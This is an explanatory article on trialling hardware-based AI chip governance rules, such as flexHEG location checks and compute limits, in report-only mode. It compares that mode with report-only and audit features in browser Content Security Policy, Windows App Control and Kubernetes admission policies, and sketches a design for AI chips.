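# Testing AI Chip Governance Rules in Report-Only Mode Before They Bind

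## What report-only mode is and which chip rules it would test

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips at a time, and several groups of researchers have proposed building usage rules into the hardware. A chip governance rule is a condition on how people may use an AI chip, checked by the chip itself or a device beside it. A rule might restrict where the chip can be used or cap the computation that goes into one model. Some proposals would also let an outside body change the rules after the chips have gone on sale. The rules could then keep up with the technology, but a single faulty rule could stop many chips at once.

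Report-only mode tests a new rule before it binds. The chips apply the rule to their real work and record each case it would have stopped, without stopping any of them. Engineers also call this shadow, audit, log-only or simulate mode. Web browsers, Windows and Kubernetes (software that manages large groups of servers) already offer versions of it.

### One wrong number in a location rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a location rule based on timing. A chip exchanges a message with a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, and the round trip takes longer the farther apart they are. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 14 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,400 kilometres of cable from the landmark. Because the operator (the company or institution that runs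 the chips) can delay a message but not speed it up, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) describes such checks as hard to falsify, though much less precise than GPS. A chip that cannot confirm it is in a permitted location drops into a restricted mode.

Suppose a rule authority (the body or group of bodies whose signatures can change the rules) sends a rule of this type to 200,000 chips. The rule comes with a latency table, which gives the longest permitted round trip for each landmark, and one entry is mistakenly set to 4 milliseconds instead of 14. A lawful data centre with 20,000 of these chips is 900 kilometres of cable from that landmark and has no other within range. A message needs at least 9 milliseconds to make the round trip, so at the next check all 20,000 chips stop running, even though the operator has done nothing wrong and the code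 works as intended.

In report-only mode, the chips hold the same table, exchange the same messages and reach the same wrong verdict. Each chip then writes a would-block record, a log entry for something the rule would have blocked, and continues its job. The rule authority receives 20,000 records from one registered site, all for the same landmark, with delays of nine or ten milliseconds. That pattern suggests that the error is in the table, and the authority can correct one number before anyone loses work.

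Enforcing mode and report-only mode use the same evaluator, the code that decides whether a workload breaks a rule. When the evaluator finds a violation, a chip in report-only mode writes a record of it instead of taking the enforcement action (refusing the job, slowing down, or locking) that it would take in enforcing mode.

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false block is a block, real or recorded, of a workload that the rule's makers meant to allow. The mistyped table produces 20,000 of these. A missed violation is a workload that they meant to stop but the evaluator allowed. If the typist had entered 140 milliseconds in the table, chips on another continent would have met the limit, and the log would have stayed empty.

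### The flexHEG design

A proposal called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, describes chips that could receive such a rule after sale. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, devised the original concept, and the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, all dated April 2025. The aim is to let rival states check each other's promises about AI development without seeing trade or military secrets. The hardware would do the checking because there is no inspector whom every major power would trust.

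A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and its memory. If sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, a circuit wipes the secret keys inside. Designers could also have it destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from everything else in the device so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The same enclosure contains the guarantee processor, an auxiliary processor between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the instructions and data that pass in and out, encrypt them, and sign statements about them. Guarantee processors on different chips can exchange signed messages, which lets them check a job that runs across a whole data centre.

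The guarantee processor applies a ruleset, the signed set of rules that a chip holds at a given time. Enforcement is optional, so a flexHEG chip could just produce proof of what its operator has done with it and leave any response to governments. Report-only mode matters when the guarantee processor is instead configured to block work itself.

### The kinds of rule

Location rules are one of six kinds of rule that recur in the proposals. They give considerable power to whoever runs the landmarks, who can in effect switch off a chip by having the landmarks stop answering it. Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous messages and landmarks from several states as partial remedies.

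A limit on training compute caps the number of arithmetic operations that may go into one model. Each guarantee processor keeps a count and attaches it to any result it passes on. This count is easy to get wrong. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a count of 3,000. If the first chip adds that figure to its own 2,000, it counts those operations twice and gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. An evaluator that overcounted at this rate would stop a lawful run at three-fifths of its allowed compute. To prevent this, the paper's design stores a separate count for each contributing chip.

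The same rule can also allow training it should block. A developer could train a model up to the limit, take the result out, and bring it back disguised as fresh data for a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne propose delaying unexplained outside data for months. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permit that a chip needs to perform certain jobs or to run at all. The authority that issues the licence revokes it by declining to renew it. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely, because an owner could block a "stop" signal from reaching the chip.

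A cluster-size rule lets chips run freely if they are in a small group whose connection to the outside is too narrow for it to work as part of a larger cluster. Other rules would require evaluations, automated tests of what a model can do, at intervals during training. The chips would halt the run if the developer skipped a test or the model scored above a set level. The last kind of rule keeps model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, encrypted. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) proposed releasing the weights of large models only after the models had passed the required evaluations.

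These rules need very different evaluators. A location or licence check compares a measurement or a date with a stored value, so false blocks are likely to come from wrong values, as in the opening case. Judging what type of training a chip is doing from its power use, memory patterns and network traffic requires a statistical classifier, and Petrie and Aarne expect false positives or false negatives depending on how the classifier's makers tune it. They also note that a developer whose lawful job fails the check may not want to reveal the job to clear it. Infrequent false positives are among their 25 design goals, but they don't specify a rate. Running the evaluator on real fleets without enforcement is one way to estimate how often false positives occur.

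Some distinctions are impossible for any evaluator to make. For example, a search for security holes in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the user means to fix the holes or exploit them.

### How a new ruleset reaches the chips

A ruleset reaches the chip in an update to its firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. The guarantee processor holds a list of public keys, each belonging to a party with a say over the rules. When an update arrives, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of it, checks each attached signature against the list, ignores duplicates, and accepts the update if at least *k* of the *n* listed parties have signed. Anyone who controls more than *n* − *k* of the keys can therefore block a change. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from the strictest version, in which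 *k* equals *n* and a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign. They doubt that a major state would accept an arrangement in which the others could outvote it.

Each update also expires after a set lifetime, tracked by a clock on the device, which gives operators a reason to install new ones. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example, and perhaps one month for the first firmware so that its makers can patch bugs quickly. If an update expires and the operator has installed nothing newer, the chip either locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset, a restrictive minimum that might still allow small clusters and a list of pre-approved workloads. The baseline is a much milder penalty than a lockdown, but Aarne and Petrie think it too difficult for early versions of the technology. If the approvers cannot agree on a new ruleset, some fraction of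 them, such as a majority, could sign an extension of the current one.

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to do this. Chips would need a new licence periodically, and each licence would specify the oldest firmware version that may still run. Since licences and updates can be delivered by any channel, this would work for chips with no internet connection.

Dalrymple said in the talk that rulesets should be updatable much more often, "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could use them in an emergency caused by AI. He also wanted every policy disclosed to the chips' owners, and every core function to work on a chip that can receive data but not send it.

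A faulty rule would be hard to undo under this process. Aarne and Petrie generally assume that chips block a return to an earlier version, because operators could otherwise escape a new rule by reinstalling the old firmware. The operator in the opening case therefore could not restore last month's ruleset, and an extension signed by a majority would only prolong the faulty one. The repair would require a new update with a full set of signatures, possibly from several governments, and the chips would sit idle until it arrived. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a smaller majority might suffice for changes within a fixed range to a parameter file, such as a latency table. Requiring fewer signatures would make it faster to correct a wrong number but also easier to introduce one.

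Speed affects how far an error spreads. Cautious operators can wait to see how a new ruleset affects others with a three-month lifetime, but not at ten-minute intervals, which also rule out trials that last for weeks.

### What exists in December 2026

Chips with updatable rulesets remain a proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer began work. Lawmakers and manufacturers are now pursuing the narrower goal of finding ways to learn where chips are.

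The main bill in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of AI chips to China. That version would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A House committee passed a revised text in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip, but it does not have to stop the chip from working. On-site audits would count, as would location checks by ping, the timed exchange of messages described above.

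The Semiconductor Industry Association has questioned whether even this is practical, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, told him privately that it could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing.

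An effort to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill began in July 2026, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The defence bill almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the addition. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

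Nvidia has moved ahead of Congress. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and message delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

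The location measurements behind such judgements are coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to support a rule that permits chips in Singapore and forbids them in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

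CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, favours ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warn that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. They also recommend a testing period in which companies would choose their own methods of location verification. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, could later mandate whichever worked best.

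Of these proposals, CSET's testing period comes closest to a report-only phase, but it would compare methods of finding a chip. A report-only trial instead runs one finished rule, without enforcing it, on the chips that the rule will later govern. Petrie and colleagues set out all six kinds of rule without proposing such a trial, and Dalrymple's talk does not mention one. The update procedures in the two companion reports put a signed update into force without a trial. Petrie and colleagues do expect early deployments to expose flaws in the hardware before states come to rely on it, but those deployments would test the device, and each later rule would still take effect untested.

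### Laboratory tests, log replay and partial enforcement

People often confuse report-only mode with three similar practices that software engineers already use.

Laboratory tests run the evaluator on workloads that testers have chosen or written. Petrie and Aarne call for a lot of this testing, including a collection of compliant and non-compliant workloads and attacks by hired adversaries. Because these tests can include deliberate violations, they are better than ordinary traffic for finding violations the evaluator misses. But they cover only what the testers thought of. A laboratory with six test chips at six known addresses would not have caught the typo in the latency table unless one of the six depended on the affected landmark.

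Replay applies a new evaluator to old logs. Petrie and Aarne propose it as a deterrent: inspectors would periodically improve the classifier and run it over past records, so a developer who escaped detection once could not be sure of escaping it later. Replay takes few resources and puts no load on working chips, but it can use only recorded data. For example, if the chips exchanged no messages with landmarks last spring, logs from that period can't show whether they would have complied with a location rule. A report-only trial takes the measurements a new rule needs while the chips are running.

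Under partial enforcement, a rule authority switches the rule on for a small share of chips and watches for trouble before extending it. Because those chips actually refuse work, this is the only one of the three practices that tests the enforcement action on operators' own jobs, including whether the chip restarts cleanly and how long an operator waits for help. But some operators bear real stoppages, and enforcing on even a small share of AI chips can cause wide disruption. Large training runs tie many chips into one job, which may halt if any of them drops out. If the authority picked 1 per cent of chips at random, the probability that a job on 1,000 chips included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. A rule that wrongly blocked those chips would then stop nearly every large job in the fleet. To enforce on a few chips first, the authority would have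 to choose whole clusters, and it could use report-only records to see beforehand which clusters the rule was likely to hit.

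## How web browsers, Windows and Kubernetes run rules without enforcing them

Web browsers have offered a report-only mode for one kind of security rule since August 2016, according to *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a page in MDN's reference library for web developers. Windows has a similar mode for rules about which programs may run, and Kubernetes has one for rules about changes to a group of servers. Following a single violation through each system, from the check to the log entry, shows how they differ.

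### Content Security Policy

A web page often loads scripts, images and fonts from several servers. If an attacker inserts a script into the page, the browser may run it with the same access as the site's own scripts. A Content Security Policy (CSP) reduces this risk by listing the sources that a page may use. The site's server sends the policy in a header, a line of instructions that comes with the page, and the browser applies it. If the developers forget to list a source that the site needs, the browser blocks that source and part of the page stops working.

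To test a policy first, developers can put it in a different header, Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only. A site can send both headers with the same page, as in this example adapted from http.dev's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only*:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' cdn.example
Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: script-src 'self'; report-to csp-strict
```

The enforced policy allows scripts from the site itself (`'self'`) and from an outside delivery network, cdn.example. The stricter report-only policy leaves out the delivery network. Its `report-to` entry names a destination for reports, and a third header gives that destination's address.

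Suppose the page needs a menu script from cdn.example. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft from the web's main standards body, requires the browser to have already labelled each policy "enforce" or "report". The browser first checks the request against the "report" policies, finds that the strict one does not allow cdn.example, and creates a violation report. It then uses the same matching procedure to check the request against the "enforce" policies. The enforced policy allows cdn.example, so the browser fetches the script. The visitor sees a working menu, and the developers receive a report that the stricter policy would have blocked the menu script.

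The report gives the addresses of the page and the script, the part of the policy that the script violated, the policy's full text, and whether the policy was in enforcing or report-only mode. Early reports did not include the mode, so sites had to record it themselves and update the record whenever they switched. The security researcher Scott Helme notes in *csp reports now indicate their disposition* that many people forgot. A developer reading those early reports could easily think a script had been blocked when it had only been reported.

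Browsers also leave some information out of reports. They remove usernames and passwords from addresses. If a server redirected the request, they report the original address, because the new one might contain information that the page isn't allowed to access. When the violation is a script written directly into the page, the report includes at most its first 40 characters, and only if the policy is set to include them.

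If the developers give no report address, the header has no effect, according to MDN, except that under W3C's procedure the browser still signals the violation inside the page, where the site's own scripts could detect it. Without such a script, the browser checks every request and nobody learns the result. If the browser can't read any of the policy's instructions, it discards the policy. In both cases the developers see an empty log, just as they would if the policy were working and nothing violated it. They can check whether it is working by loading a forbidden script on purpose.

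Browsers ignore one CSP instruction, `sandbox`, in report-only mode. This may be because `sandbox` restricts a whole page from the start, leaving no single request to report, whereas most CSP rules apply to one request at a time.

W3C expects developers to start with their best guess at a policy, watch the reports, and enforce the policy once they are confident in it. They can then test a stricter version in the report-only header while the first stays in force.

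### Audit mode in Windows

App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC), lets an organisation decide which programs, scripts and drivers may run on its computers. A policy can identify trusted software by its publisher's digital signature or by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file. Hash rules are more exact but cause more false blocks over time. Updating a program changes its hash, so the policy blocks the new version until an administrator adds the new hash.

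One line in the policy file turns on audit mode. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* lists it as option 3, which is on by default. An administrator switches the policy to enforcing mode by deleting that line.

Suppose an employee opens an accounting program that the policy does not cover. Windows checks the program's signature and hash against the policy and finds no rule that allows it. In audit mode, Windows writes event 3076 to its log and opens the program. In enforcing mode, it writes event 3077 and refuses to open it. According to Microsoft's *WDAC debugging and troubleshooting*, the entry for a block records the file's location and hashes, the process that tried to start it, and the policy responsible. If two policies would each block the program, Windows writes two entries, so entries can outnumber blocked programs. Further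 entries, numbered 3089, list the file's signatures and why each one failed.

Even a detailed log may not show whether a block was a mistake. Microsoft gives the example of a policy that blocks PowerShell, a command tool that comes with Windows. The administrator built the policy from a template for a locked-down version of Windows that forbids such tools. The block was a mistake only if the administrator didn't know this, and the log entries would be the same either way.

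Microsoft's *Plan for App Control for Business lifecycle policy management* recommends that administrators deploy a policy in audit mode, read the events, correct the rules and deploy it again, until the remaining events are ones they expect. Some events may remain because a good policy still records software that the organisation wants to block. Administrators then create an enforcing version and release it to computers in stages. They repeat the process when the organisation changes which software it trusts.

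Windows can speed up the corrections by generating new "allow" rules from the audit log. But the log covers everything that ran without permission, possibly including malware, so Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* tells administrators to check the generated rules and remove any for software they do not want. Similarly, a rule authority that relaxed a chip rule until the would-block records stopped might allow some of the workloads it meant to stop.

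Audit mode can also slow computers down and change how some programs behave, according to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*. The slowdown can happen because Windows records which files have passed an enforced policy, so it need not check them each time, but does not do this for audit policies.

### Boot Audit on Failure

The most serious false block in App Control involves a driver that Windows needs to start. If an enforcing policy blocks that driver, the computer may fail to start, and then it cannot download a corrected policy.

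If a policy blocks a boot-critical driver, option 10, "Boot Audit on Failure", makes Windows put the policy into audit mode and continue starting up. The administrator can then find the cause in the event log. Microsoft's *Enforce App Control for Business policies* strongly recommends the option for the first group of computers to receive an enforcing policy. It also recommends option 9, which lets a user turn off enforcement for one session from a menu that appears before Windows starts. If the first group has no trouble, administrators can remove both options and restart the rollout.

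The safeguard applies only to drivers that Windows needs in order to start. If the policy wrongly blocks the accounting program, the program stays blocked. A computer that has switched to audit mode otherwise works normally, so administrators who do not check the log might not realise that it has stopped enforcing the policy.

A chip with a similar fallback could keep working after a faulty update while the rule authority gathered signatures for a repair. But an operator who learned to cause the failure that triggers the fallback could turn off enforcement at will. A company that uses App Control on its own computers has little reason to do so.

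### A Windows rule that starts enforcing itself

Organisations write App Control policies for their own computers. In 2026 Microsoft introduced a rule for other people's computers, which is a closer parallel to a chip governance rule. It covers kernel drivers, which run in the most privileged part of Windows. Windows had continued to trust drivers signed under an old programme in which publishers held their own signing keys. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, explains that this had led to abuse and stolen credentials. Under the new rule, Windows accepts only drivers that Microsoft has certified and older ones on a list of reputable drivers. Microsoft compiled the list from two years of data on billions of driver loads.

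Microsoft added the rule in the April 2026 update for recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025, and every computer starts in what Microsoft calls evaluation mode. If a driver breaks the rule, Windows logs event 3076 but still loads the driver. Once a computer has completed 100 hours of use and three restarts (two for a server) without a violation, it automatically switches to enforcing mode. Any violation resets both counts to zero. Waxman explains that Windows counts both hours and restarts because some drivers load when the computer starts and others only while it is running.

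A computer used for eight hours each working day would reach 100 hours in two and a half weeks, and a server that runs all the time would reach it in just over four days. Waxman writes that evaluation mode protects people who use an untrusted driver for legitimate but less frequent purposes. That is probably true for a driver that loads every week. It is much less likely for one that runs a laboratory instrument once a year, because the computer could finish its evaluation long before anyone switched the instrument on. Microsoft's help page *The Windows Driver Policy* includes an answer for owners who ask why a driver that used to work is suddenly blocked.

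A computer that often loads an untrusted driver keeps resetting its evaluation period and never starts enforcing the rule, so its owner has a working device but does not get the extra protection. This is a reasonable compromise for a rule meant to help the owner. If a chip governance rule had the same reset, an operator could put off enforcement forever by breaking the rule once in every evaluation period.

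Owners can also override the driver rule. A company that controls its computers' startup keys can use them to sign a policy that permits its own private drivers. Anyone else can remove the rule by turning off Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the computer, and deleting the policy files. Microsoft requires a person to take these steps by hand so that malicious software cannot remove the rule. The chip proposals, by contrast, aim to stop owners from removing a rule.

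### Admission policies in Kubernetes

An engineer changes a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers) by sending a request to its API server, for example to run five copies of a program. The API server verifies the engineer's identity and permissions. Software called admission controllers then checks the request, and sometimes modifies it, before the cluster stores it, according to a training guide from KodeKloud.

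Administrators can add their own checks by writing a validating admission policy. An example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* uses the expression `object.spec.replicas <= 5` to limit a program to five copies. A separate file, called a binding, states where the policy applies and what the API server should do about a violation:

```
validationActions: [Warn, Audit]
```

Suppose an engineer asks for eight copies. With the action Deny, the API server rejects the request and returns an error that names the policy. With Warn, it accepts the request and sends the engineer a warning. With Audit, it accepts the request and notes the violation in the cluster's audit log. The line above selects both Warn and Audit. Kubernetes does not allow Deny and Warn together, because the engineer would receive the same message twice.

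Because Kubernetes stores the action in the binding, an administrator can bind one policy twice, with Deny on a test system and Audit on a live one, and later move the live system to Deny without changing the policy. With App Control, changing the mode means changing the policy file, and if the organisation signs its policies, someone has to sign the new one. This is a small task for one company but could be slow for a rule authority whose members include several governments.

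Sometimes a policy produces neither a yes nor a no, for instance because its expression contains an error. Administrators decide in advance how the API server should handle such errors. If they choose Fail, the default, the server treats the error like a violation, so in Audit mode the problem appears in the log. If they choose Ignore, the server lets the request through and the log doesn't show that the check failed. A similar setting applies when a policy depends on a separate table of values and that table is missing. A location rule for chips would need the same decision about a landmark with no entry in the latency table.

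A worked example from Kubernetes shows how the log can change when a policy starts to bind. The author writes a new policy with four conditions to replace an older admission check. Kubernetes compares the policy with the expected format of a request and catches a mistaken capital letter in a field name, which the author corrects. The author then sets the new policy to Warn, leaves the old check in force, and sends a request that breaks all four conditions. Both checks list the same four problems. Next, the author switches the new policy to Deny, removes the old check and sends the request again. Kubernetes now reports only one problem, because it stops at the first failed condition when it is going to reject a request. An engineer who fixed only that problem would have the request rejected again, and anyone comparing the number of reported problems before and after the switch might think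 that behaviour had improved.

Gatekeeper, an open-source add-on for Kubernetes, has its own settings: `deny`, `warn` and `dryrun`, which records violations without blocking or warning. It also checks what is already in the cluster and lists any violations alongside the rule. In an example from Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations*, a rule requires a label on every namespace (a named division of the cluster). Gatekeeper finds two namespaces without the label, including the one Gatekeeper itself uses.

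If an administrator forgets to choose a setting, Gatekeeper uses `deny`, so a new rule may block people before anyone has tested it. App Control only writes to a log by default, so an administrator may believe that a policy is protecting the company's computers when it isn't.

Administrators can also return an established rule to report-only mode. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends changing from `deny` to `warn` or `dryrun` when testing new rules and during migrations such as platform upgrades. An upgrade can change the requests a rule receives, so a rule that caused no trouble for a year may start wrongly blocking some. New training software could have the same effect on a rule that classifies AI workloads.

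### Testing one request instead of one rule

Kubernetes also has a dry-run request, which tests one proposed change against all the rules in force, whereas Gatekeeper's similarly named `dryrun` setting tests one rule on every request that arrives. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes how the API server runs its usual checks on a dry-run request and returns the result without saving the change.

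This works only if the checks have no side effects. An admission controller might update a record in another system each time it approves a request, in which case a dry run would cause a real change. The API server rejects a dry run unless every admission controller involved has been declared safe for dry runs. Under the original design, Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, controllers are treated as unsafe by default.

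A change that passes a dry run can still fail when it is made for real. The Knative project, which helps developers run applications on Kubernetes, points out that a dry run starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. A request could therefore pass even if the cluster cannot find the program it names.

Similarly, a chip could let an operator check whether the current ruleset would allow a planned job. This would help the operator avoid a wasted start, but the rule authority still wouldn't learn how many jobs a new rule would stop across the whole fleet.

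### Who pays for a false block

The table compares these systems with a chip governance rule like those the flexHEG reports propose. It lists Microsoft's driver policy separately from App Control because Microsoft writes that policy for computers it does not own.

| | Content Security Policy | App Control for Business | Windows driver policy | Kubernetes admission policies | Chip governance rule (proposed) |
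|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rule?** | The website's developers | The organisation's administrators | Microsoft | The cluster's administrators | The rule authority |
| **Who runs it?** | Visitors, in their browsers | The organisation, on its own computers | Each computer's owner | The organisation, on its API server | The operator, on chips with a guarantee processor |
| **Who sees the log?** | The developers | The administrators | The owner; Microsoft also receives data on blocked drivers | The administrators; with Warn, the engineer sees a message | Undecided |
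| **Who can switch modes?** | The developers | The administrators | Windows switches automatically; the owner can remove the rule | The administrators | Probably the rule authority, with a new signed update |
| **Is the subject of the rule an adversary?** | An injected script is; the site's own scripts are not | Malware is; most employees are not | A malicious driver is; the owner usually is not | Usually not; most violations are colleagues' mistakes | Possibly, if the operator wants to evade the rule |
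| **Who bears the cost of a false block?** | The website and its visitors | The organisation | The owner | The organisation | The operator |

The last row matters most for a report-only trial. When an App Control policy wrongly blocks the accounting program, it disrupts work at the company that wrote the policy. Employees complain to administrators who can change the policy and have good reason to do so quickly. A website's developers have a similar incentive because a broken page drives away visitors.

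A rule authority would lose little directly if it stopped 20,000 chips in a lawful data centre. It might accept frequent false blocks in order to miss fewer violations, because the operator would bear the losses. The operator would know exactly what had gone wrong but could not correct the rule. Records of what the rule would have blocked could give the authority the same information before any chips stopped, but the authority would still need a reason to fix the rule. The terms of the trial would have to provide one, for example by delaying the rule until the authority had answered each operator's objections.

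Microsoft's driver policy is an intermediate case. Microsoft writes the rule, and a PC owner's printer stops working if the rule blocks its driver. But Microsoft wants to keep its customers, and the owner can override the rule. An operator of governed chips would have no override, and might have no other supplier if every leading manufacturer adopted the same system.

A company testing an App Control policy wants the log to be complete, because any program missing from it may stop working once the policy is enforced. An honest chip operator would also want a complete log. But an operator who planned to break the rule would have good reason to keep its violations out of the log, and would control the workloads being measured.

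## Building a report-only mode into an AI chip

No published specification describes a report-only mode for AI chips. The design below, which nobody has built or tested, draws on the flexHEG reports and on the methods that browsers, Windows, Kubernetes and other software use to run rules without enforcing them.

### Evaluating two rulesets and enforcing one

A chip that is testing a new rule must still obey the old ones, so it holds a binding ruleset, A, and a candidate ruleset, B. Each check has three steps. An evaluator compares measurements of the chip's work with a ruleset and returns a verdict. A decision step looks up what the chip should do about that verdict. The chip then carries out the enforcement action, if there is one.

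Petrie and Aarne say the measurements could come from the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power use. In their preferred design, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip. The processor can therefore stop a job by withholding its data.

Report-only mode changes only the decision step:

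```
load(ruleset):
    if it has enough valid signatures:
        if ruleset.mode == "enforce":      A = ruleset
        if ruleset.mode == "report-only":  B = ruleset

check():
    m = read_measurements()          # one snapshot for both rulesets

    a = evaluate(A, m, limits)       # "allow", "violation" or "error"
    if a == "violation":  enforce(A.action)
    if a == "error":      enforce(A.on_error)

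    b = evaluate(B, m, limits)       # same evaluator, same limits
    count(a, b)
    if b != "allow":      write_record(B, b)
```

The code never calls `enforce` after evaluating ruleset B, so B's verdict cannot stop a job. The chip evaluates A first so that a slow or broken B does not delay a binding decision. Both rulesets use the same snapshot, so any difference between their verdicts comes from the rules, not a change in the workload.

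Envoy, a program that relays requests between online services, already does something similar. It can hold enforced and "shadow" rules in one access filter, and Envoy's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) Filter* lists separate totals for the requests each set allowed and denied. Totals alone don't show whether two sets of rules block the same jobs. If A blocks 20 jobs and B would block 20, they may be the same 20 jobs or 40 different ones, so the pseudocode counts pairs of verdicts. Envoy also attaches the shadow result to each request, which lets an administrator pair it with the enforced result.

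Some rules also need their own stored state. Suppose A limits a training run to 10^26 operations and B would lower the limit to 5 × 10^25. A run that passes B's limit continues, and every later check finds another violation. If B were enforced, the run would have stopped at the first one. The chip should mark the first violation in each job so that readers of the log do not mistake one long run for thousands of runs that B would have blocked.

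Early trials might not need new chips. Petrie and Aarne describe software checks that run on the ordinary processors managing the AI chips, with security hardware to confirm which software is running. They point out that such checks cannot enforce a rule, because a developer could run different software. That matters less when the rule is not supposed to block anything. A software trial would test the evaluator's decisions, but not whether the evaluator fits on a guarantee processor.

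### Who can change the mode

The pseudocode reads the mode from inside the signed ruleset, so changing the mode invalidates the signatures. If the mode were an ordinary server setting, an operator could switch a binding rule to report-only and keep working, or an intruder could switch a report-only rule to binding and stop the chips.

Moving a rule from report-only to enforcing should require fresh signatures, as many as for any new binding rule. An approver who signed a trial agreed only to collect records, and those records may give them a reason to refuse enforcement. The drawback is that approvers get a second chance to veto the rule. If five approvers must all agree, one could sign the trial and later refuse to sign the switch, leaving the rule in report-only mode indefinitely. The approvers could instead sign an automatic switch-on date at the start, but they would then be agreeing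 to enforcement before seeing any results.

Returning a binding rule to report-only mode is urgent when the rule is stopping lawful work. Approval from three of the five approvers might be enough, like the smaller majority that Petrie and Aarne suggest for parameter changes. But those three could then suspend a restriction that all five had agreed to. One compromise would be to let three approvers suspend the rule for 14 days and require all five to extend the suspension.

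Suppose version 7 of the firmware runs a rule in report-only mode and version 8 enforces it. The two versions should differ only in the mode. If engineers also rewrite the evaluator, the trial will have tested different code from the code that enforces the rule. Approvers can check that the evaluator hasn't changed by comparing digital fingerprints of the two copies before they sign.

An operator can put off installing version 8 until version 7 expires or a new licence requires the change. With three-month licences, some chips could stay in report-only mode for up to three months after others start enforcing the rule.

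Other parties need to know which chips are in which mode. A chip's attestation, a signed statement about its identity and state, should list both rulesets and their modes. Otherwise a government might accept a report-only compute limit as proof that a rival had capped its training runs.

### Which rules can run report-only

A rule can run in report-only mode if the chip can check whether the rule has been broken before enforcing it. Location rules and compute limits can work this way because the chip enforces them with a refusal, which it can skip. Other rules work by withholding something a job needs or changing the job's output, so they must be partly in force before there is anything to observe.

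| Rule | What the chip can record without enforcing | What still has to happen during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Whether the chip would have failed the check | Chips exchange messages with landmarks |
| **Training compute limit** | When a run would have reached the limit | Chips attach operation counts to the data they exchange |
| **Required evaluations** | Whether a skipped test or a high score would have halted the run | The tests run and take up chip time |
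| **Cluster size, enforced by withholding keys** | Which connections the rule would have refused | Chips encrypt the traffic between them |
| **Encrypted weights** | Where unencrypted weights went | Chips encrypt at least a test copy |
| **Operating licence** | When a chip would have lost permission to run | The authority issues licences and operators install them |

If a rule limits training to 10^26 operations and a run needs 1.2 × 10^26, the guarantee processors write a would-block record when the count passes the limit and let the run continue. The final count shows that the rule would have blocked the last sixth of the run.

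In Petrie and Aarne's design, counting operations can itself interrupt a job. The counts that travel with the data take up little space, about 30 megabytes for a million chips. But before a chip streams data out, it declares how many more operations it might perform while sending, and it must halt the stream if it exceeds that number. The months-long delay on unexplained outside data can also hold up a job. If engineers removed only the final refusal, both interruptions would remain. A report-only version has to replace each stop with a record, which makes the count less reliable.

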